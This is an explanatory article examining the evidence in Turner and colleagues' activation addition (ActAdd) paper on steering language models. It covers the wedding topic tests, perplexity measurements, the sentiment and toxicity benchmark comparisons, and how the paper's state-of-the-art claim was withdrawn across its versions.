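# Quantitative evaluations in the activation addition (ActAdd) paper by Turner et al.

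## The method, its settings and the versions of the paper

Activation addition (ActAdd) changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the request. A user picks two short prompts that differ in some property, such as "Love" and "Hate", runs the model on each, and records the model's internal values at one chosen layer. The user then subtracts one record from the other, scales the result, and adds it to the model's internal state while the model processes a third text. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the third text is "I hate you because". The unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", but with "Love" minus "Hate" added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

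An example like that proves little, because a model's output varies from run to run and the researchers chose which run to print. The paper's measurements are therefore more informative. They cover how far ActAdd shifts topic, sentiment and toxicity, and how much it reduces fluency and factual knowledge. Most of the early measurements use GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

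Fine-tuning controls a language model by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training and then keeps. Prompt engineering changes the input. Activation engineering, the family that includes ActAdd, alters the activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, and leaves the weights and input unchanged. Earlier methods in this family needed some training of their own. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a separate classifier for every attribute, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) ran an optimization for every new vector. ActAdd instead needs ordinary runs of the model and one pair of prompts.

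### Tokens, layers and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so "weddings" with a space in front is one token, while "Weddings" with a capital and no space splits into "W", "edd" and "ings". Turner and colleagues therefore put a space before their steering prompts.

GPT-2-XL represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers, which passes through 48 layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens (attention), does further computation at each position separately, and adds its results to the vector already there. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will process it along with everything else.

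After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm of that probability, the log-probability. It is 0 for a token the model was certain of, −0.69 for a token with probability one half, and about −4.6 for one with probability one in a hundred. Averaging log-probabilities over a text gives a measure of how well the model predicted it, and perplexity is the same measure on a friendlier scale:

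$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to the *k*-th token given the tokens before it. If a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −2.08. The average is −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or about 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

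The ActAdd experiments use perplexity in two ways. In the topic tests, the researchers feed existing web text to the steered model and check whether it predicts that text better than it did before steering. In the sentiment and toxicity tests, they use a separate model to score text that the steered model has generated, and treat the resulting perplexity (listed in the tables as disfluency) as a rough measure of how natural the writing is. The measure is rough because dull and repetitive text is also easy to predict.

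### The algorithm

The two steering prompts form a contrast pair: a positive prompt with the property that the user wants more of, and a negative prompt with its opposite or with nothing in particular. The user also chooses an injection layer, *l*, and an injection coefficient, *c*. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Pad the shorter steering prompt on the right, with spaces, until both have the same number of tokens.
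2. Run the model on the positive prompt and record the residual stream at the input to layer *l*, at every token position.
3. Do the same for the negative prompt.
4. Subtract the second record from the first, position by position. The result is the steering vector.
5. Run the model on the user's own prompt as far as the input to layer *l*.
6. Multiply the steering vector by *c*, add it to the activations of the user's prompt from the first position onward, and let the forward pass continue.

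In symbols, the new activation at position *i* is

$$\tilde{h}^{\,l}_{i} = h^{\,l}_{i} + c\,\bigl(h^{\,l}_{+,i} - h^{\,l}_{-,i}\bigr)$$

where *h* comes from the user's prompt, and *h*₊ and *h*₋ come from the contrast pair.

In a toy model whose residual stream has two numbers per position instead of 1,600, suppose the positive prompt gives (3, 1) at layer *l* and the negative prompt gives (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1), and multiplying it by *c* = 2 gives (4, −2). If the user's prompt has (0, 5) at that position, adding the two gives (4, 3), and the model continues from there. A negative *c* would push the result toward the negative prompt.

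A steering vector is a grid of numbers with one row per token position. "Anger" and "Calm" are two tokens each, and the tokenizer puts an end-of-text marker in front, so the vector has three rows of 1,600 numbers. The first row is all zeros because both prompts begin with the same marker and each position in this kind of model depends only on itself and earlier positions, which makes the two prompts' activations identical at the first position. If the user's prompt is longer than the steering vector, its later tokens receive no direct addition, but attention in later layers carries the effect to them from the altered positions.

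ActAdd also requires choosing where in the prompt to add the steering vector. Turner and colleagues found that adding it later steered the model more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably brothe model's syntax. They added it at the front throughout. Inference-Time Intervention, a similar method that Li and colleagues developed independently in 2023, adds the same vector at every position and needs dozens of examples to compute it.

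### Choosing a contrast pair

Subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common and, in principle, leaves only the difference the user cares about. The researchers say that adding the positive prompt's activations alone works less well. The only evidence they print is one failed example, in which the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk" despite a vector made from "Love" and a blank prompt, added at layer 10 with *c* = 3. This example doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out "Hate", because they also report that the love vector works best at layer 6. For users who want a neutral negative prompt, they recommend repeated spaces and warn against the end-of-text marker.

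Turner et al. also subtract "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". They find it notable that such pairs steer toward weddings even though both prompts contain the word, and conclude that ActAdd "works above token-level". That conclusion seems too quick for this pair, because the extra words "do not" shift everything after them by two positions. "Weddings" in the first prompt therefore lines up with "talk" in the second, and the word never cancels. Another pair they mention, "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings", does line up and would support the conclusion better.

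Turner et al. also tested more directly whether steering only slips an extra word into the prompt. If it did, the raw input vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" should work as well as the activations at layer 20. They added the difference between those input vectors at layer 20, and the completions became barely angrier, if at all. Activations from just before layer 2, added at the same place, had a noticeable effect, although the output swung between insults and "you're a very nice person". The full layer-20 vector had a stronger effect than either. These are impressions from reading samples, not scores, but they suggest that the model's own processing of the two words produces much of the steering effect.

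### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

Contrast pairs from the paper's demonstrations came with quite different settings:

| Positive prompt | Negative prompt | *l* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to praise | Intent to hurt | 6 | 15 |
| Love | Hate | 6 | 5 |
| I NEVER talk about people getting hurt | I talk about people getting hurt | 15 | 4 |
| Anger | Calm | 20 | 10 |
| Bush did 9/11 because | (blank) | 23 | 1 |
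| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The Eiffel Tower is in France | 24 | 10 |

The researchers found these values by grid search, which means trying combinations of *l* and *c* and keeping one that works. They usually searched *c* from 3 to 20 and *l* from 6 to 24, which gives 342 combinations in whole-number steps, but the 9/11 vector has a coefficient of 1, well below that range. They do not give the step size or the number of settings they tried for each pair, and they state that their account of the search "does not have complete statistics", so readers cannot tell how many settings failed. Turner and colleagues say that, in their experience, the same *l* and *c* carry over fairly well between pairs at a similar level of abstraction in the same model, which would reduce the searching a user has to do.

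Turner et al. compared the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector with the length of the residual stream it is added to. At a coefficient of *c* = 10, the scaled vector is nearly ten times as long as the original residual stream. By their rough estimate, about 90% of the residual stream at the altered positions then comes from the steering vector, and the rest comes from the user's words. Different contrast pairs give vectors of different lengths, so the same *c* can make a small change for one pair and a large change for another.

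If the coefficient *c* is too large, the model breaks down. With the "weddings constantly" pair at layer 20 and *c* = 100, GPT-2-XL produced garbled English that included "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore". The researchers say the model can be steered much further toward weddings before its general competence suffers, but that they don't understand when large coefficients do damage.

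For the early demonstrations, the team sampled text at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.3, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 30% of the probability. They also used a frequency penalty of 1.0, which discourages repetition. The top-p value later struck them as odd, so they asked someone who did not know their settings to tune the unsteered model. That person preferred a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.5, and the demonstrations still worked when the team reran them with those values.

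Turner et al. are also fairly open about selection elsewhere. They iterated over prompt pairs until they had some that worked, printed the most compelling of three completions for each, and left out one of twelve steering vectors because its first three completions were unimpressive. GPT-2-XL was the third model they tried, because they couldn't tell whether failures with the smaller GPT-2 models came from the steering or the model. This selection is not unusual for a demonstration, but it means that the printed examples show what ActAdd can do when it works well, and that estimates of how often it works have to come from the batch experiments.

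### Versions of the paper

The work first appeared as a forum post, "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector", which LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page dates to May 13, 2023. *ActAdd*, a later summary post on the Alignment Forum, gives "activation addition" as the method's new name. The paper went through five versions on the preprint server arXiv and then another revision for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

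| Date | Version | Models and main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Forum post | GPT-2-XL |
| August 2023 | v1 | GPT-2 only; topic steering, factual knowledge and running cost |
| September 2023 | v2 | Revision before the tests on other model families |
| November 2023 | v3 | Adds GPT-J-6B and Llama-13B |
| June 2024 | v4 | Adds OPT and Llama 3, with sentiment and toxicity benchmarks |
| October 2024 | v5 | New title |
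| After v5 | ICLR revision | Benchmarks rerun, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B; no state-of-the-art claim |

GPT-J-6B comes from the research group EleutherAI, and the Llama and OPT models come from Meta. The paper's original title was *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, which changed to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* in version 5. The ICLR revision has the same title as version 5 and lists Juan J. Vazquez as an additional author.

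The versions differ in more than wording, so citations of "the ActAdd paper" can refer to rather different evidence. The 2023 versions contain no sentiment or toxicity benchmarks. In the first abstract, Turner and colleagues write that the method "preserves off-target model performance", meaning performance on matters unrelated to the steering. In the ICLR revision, they write that it does so "sometimes", and they no longer present ActAdd as the best available method on any benchmark. They also raised top-p, a sampling setting, from 0.3 to 1.0, so that the model draws from its whole vocabulary, including unlikely words. The revision's fluency figures therefore can't be compared directly with how fluent the early GPT-2-XL samples look.

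An early version of the paper has a 2024 copyright line from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but the line comes from the association's formatting template and does not show that the association published the paper. The researchers submitted the later revision to ICLR 2025.

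## Topic steering: the wedding vector on GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues use weddings as their running example. The topic is easy to measure because it has a small, distinctive vocabulary that a program can count. In the contrast pair, the positive prompt is the word "weddings" and the negative prompt is a space. For the tests on web text, the ICLR revision, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, lists an injection layer of 16 and a coefficient of 1, which is lower than in most of the demonstrations.

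### Predicting web text

OpenWebText is a public recreation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The researchers drew 300,000 documents from it, half with at least one of nine words ("wedding", "weddings", "wed", "marry", "married", "marriage", "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon") and half with none. This filter is loose, since a footballer's biography that contains "married" once counts as wedding-related. So they also grouped the documents by the share of their words that came from the list, in steps of half a percentage point, and kept only groups of more than 1,000 documents.

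They then split each document into sentences and ran GPT-2-XL on every sentence with and without the vector. Scoring by sentence is stricter because the vector alters only the start of a text, so any damage would be harder to detect in a long document. They left out predictions from the altered positions, which are often nonsense. That seems fair, since a user's prompt is normally longer than the vector, so the model doesn't write its continuation from those positions. They also deleted runs of null characters, an invisible filler that the steered model predicts less well for reasons they could not explain.

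The result for each group of documents is a perplexity ratio. Write *L* for a document's average log-probability per token, so that its perplexity is exp(−*L*). Dividing the steered perplexity by the unsteered one gives

$$\frac{\exp(-L_{\text{steered}})}{\exp(-L_{\text{unsteered}})} = \exp\bigl(-(L_{\text{steered}} - L_{\text{unsteered}})\bigr)$$

The difference in the inner brackets is the document's gain in average log-probability. If *X* is the mean of that gain over all documents in a group, the group's ratio is

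$$\text{perplexity ratio} = \exp(-X)$$

A gain of 0.04, for example, gives a ratio of exp(−0.04), or about 0.96. Turner and colleagues print the formula as −exp(*X*), which cannot be right because it would give −1.04 here, and a ratio of two positive numbers is never negative. Their chart shows positive ratios that fall as prediction improves, so the minus sign probably belongs inside the brackets.

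On documents without wedding words, the ratio was about 1, so the vector made no visible difference. The ratio fell steadily as wedding words became more common, to about 0.96 where they made up 3% of the text. The reciprocal of the ratio is the factor by which the typical token's probability changed, so even at 0.96 the effect was small, with the model giving each token about 4% more probability on average.

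Even though perplexity on unrelated text stayed flat, the steered model could be more likely to bring up weddings in any context. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the words that actually come next. Suppose "wedding" has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next word at some point in an article about shipping, and steering triples it. All the other words together lose only about 0.02% of their probability, too little to show up on a perplexity chart. A commenter on *ActAdd* suggested that something like this was happening. The test does rule out widespread damage to ordinary prediction at this setting, and the team checked factual knowledge separately with a set of questions called ConceptNet.

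### Which words became more likely

A lower perplexity on wedding documents could have some cause unrelated to weddings, so the researchers also looked at individual tokens. They took 500 of the documents, about 500,000 tokens in all, and averaged the change in log-probability for every token that appeared more than 20 times. These are some of the largest changes in each direction:

| Token | Mean change in log-probability | Probability multiplied by |
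|---|---|---|
| bride | +1.623 | 5.07 |
| br | +1.139 | 3.12 |
| wedding | +1.027 | 2.79 |
| weddings | +1.009 | 2.74 |
| OG | +0.868 | 2.38 |
| married | +0.859 | 2.36 |
| 08 | +0.705 | 2.02 |
| dress | +0.598 | 1.82 |
| Apple | −0.303 | 0.74 |
| BP | −0.347 | 0.71 |
| Image | −0.370 | 0.69 |

The last column is the exponential of the one before it. Turner and colleagues describe the change for "bride" as a 500% increase, but becoming five times as likely is an increase of about 400%. Where "bride" was the next word, the unsteered model typically gave it a probability of about 1 in 770, and the steered model about 1 in 150.

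Most of the tokens with the largest gains have an obvious link to weddings, including "br", which can begin "bridal". The tokens with the largest losses have no common theme and changed much less. This is good evidence that the vector steers the model toward weddings. The gains would also explain most of the drop in perplexity. If 3% of a document's words are wedding words and each gains about 1 in log-probability, the average gain is 0.03 and the perplexity ratio is 0.97, close to the 0.96 in the chart.

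The tokens "OG" and "08" don't fit the wedding topic. The researchers conjecture that GPT-2-XL stores them in directions that overlap with wedding words (superposition), but they did not test this. Chance seems at least as worth considering, because both tokens are very unlikely without steering, the cutoff includes tokens that appear as few as 21 times, and a search through thousands of tokens will turn up a few odd ones.

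### Is the vector just a hidden word?

If adding the vector amounts to slipping the word "weddings" into the prompt, a user could simply type the word. To test this, the researchers compared the steered model with an unsteered model that had "weddings" in front of every sentence. The last two columns convert their ratios into changes in the typical token's probability:

| Sentences | Ratio with ActAdd | Ratio with the word in front | Probability with ActAdd | Probability with the word in front |
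|---|---|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 | +14.3% | +12.4% |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 | +0.6% | −11.7% |

The vector and the extra word did about equally well on wedding sentences, but the extra word made prediction considerably worse on unrelated sentences, while the vector did not harm it.

Turner and colleagues list OpenWebText as the source of these sentences, but they had published the same four ratios in May 2023, before the OpenWebText test, for sentences that GPT-4 wrote about trends in the wedding and shipping industries. The ratios were therefore almost certainly measured on GPT-4's text. That would also explain why 0.875 is so far below the 0.96 from web pages, since a summary of the wedding industry mentions weddings often.

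As a test of prompting, this is not a fair fight. A sentence about container ships that opens with a stray "weddings" is odd English, and some of the 11.7% loss may come from the oddness and have nothing to do with weddings. Putting an unrelated word such as "tables" in front would have helped to separate the two, but the researchers report no such control. Someone who wanted wedding talk would write an instruction, such as a request to mention weddings often. The team acknowledged this at the time and said that the comparison was only meant to test the hidden-word hypothesis. (The sentiment and toxicity benchmarks include actual prompting baselines.)

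Even for that narrower purpose, the two conditions are more alike than they seem. To keep the lengths equal, the researchers put a space in front of each sentence in the ActAdd condition, and the steering vector is "weddings" minus a space. With *c* = 1, the activations at the front position therefore become

$$h_{\text{space}} + 1\cdot(h_{\text{weddings}} - h_{\text{space}}) = h_{\text{weddings}}$$

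If both spaces are the same token, their activations cancel exactly, and from layer 16 onward the front position holds what it would hold if the user had typed "weddings". The only difference from typing the word is that the earlier layers processed the rest of the sentence with a space in front instead.

Turner and colleagues call the result "good evidence that ActAdd is using some other mechanism, at least in part". They are right that the vector is not equivalent to a typed word, but in this experiment it is still a hidden word that only the later layers can process. The ratios suggest that in GPT-2-XL, most of the harm to unrelated text comes from the early layers, and the later layers are enough to get the benefit. This finding leaves much of the hidden-word hypothesis viable for this vector.

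The case against the hypothesis is better for "Anger" minus "Calm", which the researchers add at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. Nothing cancels there, and no typed word could add ten times the difference between two words to a third. The two words' input vectors have only a weak effect at layer 20, which may be partly because they are short, since activations in GPT-2-XL grow considerably over the first layers. The researchers did correct for size with the activations from just before layer 2, enlarging them about 2.9 times to match the layer-20 vector. This made the effect stronger, but it was still weaker than that of the layer-20 vector itself. Judging from the samples, the layers in between therefore add something that matters for anger.

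### How often the model brings up weddings

To test topic steering more directly than by measuring how well the model predicts existing text, the researchers had GPT-2-XL continue "I went up to my friend and said" for 40 tokens. They counted a completion as a success if it contained any of the wedding words. They used the wedding vector with *c* = 1 and generated 200 completions for each of the model's 48 layers. They say they ran no other settings for this experiment, so the coefficient, at least, was not picked by comparing results across several values.

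Without steering, about 2% of completions mentioned weddings. Steering already worked at the first layer and was most effective at layer 6, where over 90% of completions had a wedding word and the average completion had nearly two. The effect declined at later layers and had almost vanished by about layer 35. Adding the vector late presumably leaves too few layers to carry the information from the altered position to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

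The two tests used different layers, but the sampling settings probably also help explain how a vector that makes "wedding" less than three times as likely could produce a jump from 2% to 90%. With a top-p of 0.3, the model samples only from the most likely tokens, up to the point where their combined probability reaches 30%. Suppose "wedding" has a 7% chance at some point and the words ahead of it already add up to 30%. The model then never picks "wedding". If steering raises it to 35% and puts it first, it passes the 30% cutoff alone and the model always picks it. With unrestricted sampling, the same change would take it from 7% of completions to 35%. A completion also needs to mention a wedding only once to count, and it has many chances to do so.

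The prompt also makes it easier to steer the model toward weddings. The researchers chose it because a remark to a friend could easily lead to the subject. In another experiment, they added only part of the wedding vector (the first 10% of its 1,600 numbers, then 20%, and so on) and tried six prompts. Wedding words appeared with a smaller part of the vector for the friend prompt than for the other five, which included subjects less likely to lead to weddings, such as dieting trends.

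The 90% figure comes from layer 6, but the flat perplexity on unrelated text comes from layer 16. When the team tried every layer on the GPT-4 sentences, adding the vector before layer 9 made the shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict. Adding it at layers 10 to 17 made the wedding sentences easier to predict without this side effect. At layer 6, the damage grew quickly as the coefficient rose, while at layer 16 coefficients up to about 3 did little harm. The setting that produces the most wedding talk therefore also makes unrelated text harder to predict, so a user has to trade stronger steering against less damage to other text.

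### Other topics

In the 2024 versions, Turner and colleagues tried to show that steering also worked for topics other than weddings. They steered GPT-2-XL toward a range of topics from the prompt "Did you know that" and asked GPT-3.5 whether each text was related to the topic. At *c* = 2, the share of related texts rose by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except "art". *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* repeated the test with 1,000 steered completions per topic, 1,000 unsteered ones for comparison, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This time the share rose for every topic, by 5 to 25 points. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce even a 5-point gain on a single topic.

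The vectors also work on other topics, but the gains of 5 to 25 points are much smaller than the nearly 90 points for weddings. The weaker results came with twice the coefficient, so too small a *c* is not the obvious explanation. Neither is the low top-p, at least in the first version of the test, because all of those experiments used 0.3.

The scoring probably accounts for part of the gap. In the wedding test, a completion succeeds if "married" appears once in its 40 tokens, even if the rest is about football. A judge that reads the whole text could reasonably mark it as off-topic. A lenient judge would also shrink the gain, because it would count many unsteered texts as on-topic and leave less room for improvement. This might have happened with "art", which is broad enough that much ordinary writing could qualify. But "art" stopped being an exception when the team changed the judge and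 the sampling, so it may have been a quirk of the first setup. Model judges can also be unreliable. The team had earlier asked another OpenAI model to rate how much completions were about weddings, but many individual ratings seemed bad, so they went back to counting words.

The prompts also differ, since "Did you know that" can introduce a fact about anything, whereas a remark to a friend is a natural place for news of a wedding. Weddings may also be an easy topic because their distinctive words tend to cluster, so one mention makes the next more likely. In addition, the 90% is the best result from 48 layers. Nobody has run the wedding vector through the topic test's prompt and judge while changing one thing at a time, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

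The vectors themselves may cause some of the shortfall, since a single word describes a topic only crudely. The forum post *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* describes a follow-up that used GPT-3 to score machine-generated wedding vectors. Combining vectors that succeeded in different ways produced one that was better and more general than any of the original vectors.

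## Sentiment and toxicity benchmarks, and the withdrawn state-of-the-art claim

Turner and colleagues devised the wedding and topic tests themselves, so those results don't show how ActAdd compares with other methods. In version 4 they added two benchmarks that other groups had already used, one for toxicity and one for sentiment. In versions 4 and 5 they claimed state-of-the-art results in reducing toxicity and in turning negative text positive. They dropped the claim in the ICLR revision, after a rerun that tested ActAdd and the competing methods under the same conditions.

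### The two tests

RealToxicityPrompts contains over 100,000 text openings with toxicity scores. The language model continues an opening, and Perspective API, an automatic scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Turner et al. used a random sample of 1,000 openings and repeated the sampling five times. Many openings in a random sample are harmless, which leaves little toxicity to remove. The set-up comes from *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023), which also tested the 1,000 most toxic openings, a test Turner et al. did not adopt. The unsteered model's average score in *PREADD* was 0.375 on the most toxic openings and 0.152 on the random sample.

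For sentiment, the model receives the start of an IMDb movie review and has to continue it with the opposite sentiment. The success rate is the share of continuations that the SiEBERT classifier assigns to the target sentiment, again for a random sample of 1,000.

Both tests applied the steering vector "Love" minus "Hate" to OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The researchers used OpenAI's davinci-002 to score disfluency, and measured relevance as the similarity between numerical summaries (embeddings) of the prompt and the continuation. Steering lowered relevance in every case, for example from 0.369 to 0.329 on OPT in the toxicity test.

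### The rival methods

Prompting is the simplest alternative. Pei and colleagues put an instruction not to be toxic before the text or, for sentiment, a sentence introducing a very positive or very negative text. OPT was not trained to follow instructions, and the instruction against toxicity raised the average toxicity score from 0.152 to 0.200.

Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021) adds a second, smaller model that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired property. The method then favors tokens that raise the predicted probability of that property.

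PREADD needs no second model. It runs the language model twice for every token, with and without an extra sentence in front, and exaggerates or reverses the difference:

$$P(x) \propto P(x \mid \text{extra sentence, text})^{\alpha}\; P(x \mid \text{text})^{1-\alpha}$$

To reduce toxicity, PREADD uses an extra sentence that encourages toxic text and sets α to −1, so the formula divides the square of a word's ordinary probability by its probability after the toxic sentence. A word whose probability rises from 2% to 8% after the toxic sentence ends up at 0.5% before rescaling, while one that has a 10% probability in both cases stays at 10%. PREADD-S uses the same handwritten sentence for every prompt, and PREADD-D picks the closest match to each prompt from 1,000 toxic sentences. PREADD closely resembles ActAdd, but it applies the difference between two prompts to the output probabilities instead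 of the activations.

Air-Decoding (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also changes the output probabilities. It compares GPT-2's predictions under two short trained prefixes, one for the desired property and one for its opposite. It then reduces the effect of this comparison so that strongly positive or negative words don't displace the words that grammar requires.

### What the tables show

Turner et al. measured ActAdd and the unsteered models, and copied the other figures from the papers that introduced PREADD and Air-Decoding:

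| Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | Turner and colleagues |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.112 | 13.8 | Turner and colleagues |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | Turner and colleagues |
| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.108 | 6.7 | Turner and colleagues |
| OPT, prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | Pei and colleagues |
| OPT, FUDGE | 0.128 | 22.1 | Pei and colleagues |
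| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 51.7 | Pei and colleagues |
| OPT, PREADD-D | 0.122 | 56.6 | Pei and colleagues |
| GPT-2, Air-Decoding | 0.185 | 48.3 | Zhong and colleagues |

On these figures, ActAdd on OPT has 8% lower toxicity than PREADD-D, the best rival, and far better fluency. The sentiment results are less one-sided:

| Model and method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
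|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.445 | 9.38 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.564 | 20.95 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.417 | 6.09 |
| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.669 | 15.2 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.307 | 53.5 | 0.365 | 50.9 |
| OPT, FUDGE | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.624 | 67.1 |

The state-of-the-art claim for shifting sentiment from negative to positive compares ActAdd's score of 0.669 on Llama 3 with PREADD-S's 0.624 on OPT. The difference may partly reflect the change of model. On OPT, where both methods have a score, PREADD-S scores higher, at 0.624 to ActAdd's 0.564.

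Turner et al. write that only one method (PREADD-S) beats ActAdd at steering sentiment from positive to negative, and that it has a large fluency penalty. But FUDGE also beats ActAdd in this direction on OPT, by 0.532 to 0.432, with almost the same disfluency. In an appendix, they write that ActAdd raised positive classifications on OPT by 21 percentage points. This matches neither direction in the table, where the gains are 12 points toward positive and 26 toward negative.

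The toxicity table also has smaller problems. It lists PREADD-D's relevance score as 0.326, but the original lists it as 0.284. In the original, 0.326 is the method's toxicity on the most toxic openings, so someone probably copied the wrong column. The error favors PREADD. Turner et al. also left out a method with a reported toxicity of only 0.043, because they couldn't reproduce it and because its disfluency of 54.6 was "too high for practical use". The first reason is good, but the second is odd because they kept PREADD-D, which has a disfluency of 56.6.

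### Why the copied figures mislead

Pei and colleagues also tested the unsteered OPT model and reported a disfluency of 49.9, but Turner et al. did not copy that row. Turner et al. measured 8.9 for the same model on the same kind of prompts. PREADD's fluency therefore looks poor mostly because the two papers measured it differently.

One cause is that Pei and colleagues let the model sample from its whole vocabulary, while Turner et al. used a top-p of 0.3 before the revision, which makes the text easier to predict. FUDGE has to restrict the model to its 100 most likely tokens, and Pei and colleagues attribute FUDGE's low disfluency to that restriction. The scoring models also differed; Pei and colleagues used the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

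A fairer comparison sets each method against the unsteered OPT that the same group measured:

| Change from unsteered OPT | ActAdd | PREADD |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | −16% | −20% |
| Disfluency in the toxicity test | +55% | +13% |
| Success, positive to negative | +26 points | +46 points |
| Disfluency, positive to negative | +170% | +33% |
| Success, negative to positive | +12 points | +48 points |
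| Disfluency, negative to positive | +123% | +35% |

PREADD does better in every row (the toxicity rows use PREADD-D and the sentiment rows PREADD-S). Comparing percentage increases in disfluency may still be somewhat unfair to ActAdd, because restricted sampling gives it such a low starting point. But the comparison in version 5 is much worse. The fluency loss in its caption is 1.5 to 3 times for ActAdd and 7 times for PREADD, and the 7 comes from dividing PREADD's disfluency on one scale by unsteered OPT's on the other.

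The two groups' sentiment baselines also differ widely. Unsteered OPT turned 44.5% of negative reviews positive in Turner and colleagues' evaluation and 14.1% in Pei and colleagues', which used a different classifier. A higher baseline leaves less room for improvement, so raw gains could understate ActAdd's effect. ActAdd closed 21% of the gap between the baseline and 100% on OPT and 43% on Llama 3, while PREADD-S closed 56%.

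The significance tests don't resolve these problems, because Turner et al. used a one-sample t-test, which treats the rival method's copied score as an exact constant. A low p-value then indicates that ActAdd's average differs from that score, whatever the reason.

### The rerun under common settings

For the ICLR revision, Turner and colleagues switched to Llama-3.1-8B and ran the methods on the same tests with the same scorers. They sampled from the full vocabulary, used 2,000 prompts for toxicity and 1,000 for sentiment, and kept the love vector at layer 6 with *c* = 3. They measured disfluency with Llama-3.1-8B and sentiment with the Twitter-roBERTa classifier.

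They also added two competing methods. SelfDebias suppresses words that become more likely after a description of the unwanted text. Language model arithmetic, from *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023), generalizes PREADD by adding and subtracting the log-probabilities of several models, or of one model under several prompts. It can also include a classifier, which it runs only on the most likely next tokens because checking the whole vocabulary would take too long.

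Turner et al. added a second set of prompts to the toxicity test, taken from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. Dekoninck and colleagues had earlier tested their method on toxic messages from the same board.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.269 | 20.5 |
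| Language model arithmetic | 0.104 | 15.8 | 0.232 | 17.9 |
| The same with a classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |
| SelfDebias | 0.123 | 18.2 | 0.299 | 22.8 |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.234 | 19.3 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, ActAdd cut toxicity by 20%, about as much as PREADD and FUDGE, but its text was the least fluent on that benchmark. On /pol/, it came last among the six methods, cutting toxicity by 6% compared with 37% for the best method, and disfluency rose to two and a half times the unsteered level. A smaller coefficient would probably have harmed fluency less, but there was little toxicity reduction to give up in exchange.

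The failure on /pol/ is consistent with Hao (2025), *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, which found that vectors made from contrasting examples work reliably only in contexts like those they came from, and that they harm a model's overall perplexity. Angry forum posts are very different from the single words "Love" and "Hate", which may explain the failure, but the revision has no experiment that would confirm this.

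In the sentiment test, ActAdd finished in the middle:

| Method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.207 | 17.2 | 0.200 | 18.5 |
| ActAdd | 0.395 | 29.2 | 0.349 | 29.3 |
| Prompting | 0.265 | 17.9 | 0.246 | 18.4 |
| FUDGE | 0.367 | 17.9 | 0.302 | 19.8 |
| SelfDebias | 0.275 | 18.5 | 0.236 | 20.4 |
| PREADD | 0.420 | 19.3 | 0.339 | 19.1 |
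| Language model arithmetic | 0.423 | 16.7 | 0.378 | 16.7 |
| The same with a classifier | 0.471 | 17.0 | 0.459 | 17.5 |

ActAdd roughly matched PREADD, beat FUDGE and clearly beat prompting, but its disfluency was again the highest. In version 5, PREADD's disfluency on OPT was about three to four times ActAdd's, but under common settings it was lower than ActAdd's in all four comparisons and, on /pol/, equal to the unsteered model's.

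### The researchers' explanation

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* says that ActAdd "initially" seemed to reach the state of the art, but that "stronger methods have since been released" and that the standardized tests on /pol/ show no consistent lead. It also acknowledges the substantial rise in perplexity.

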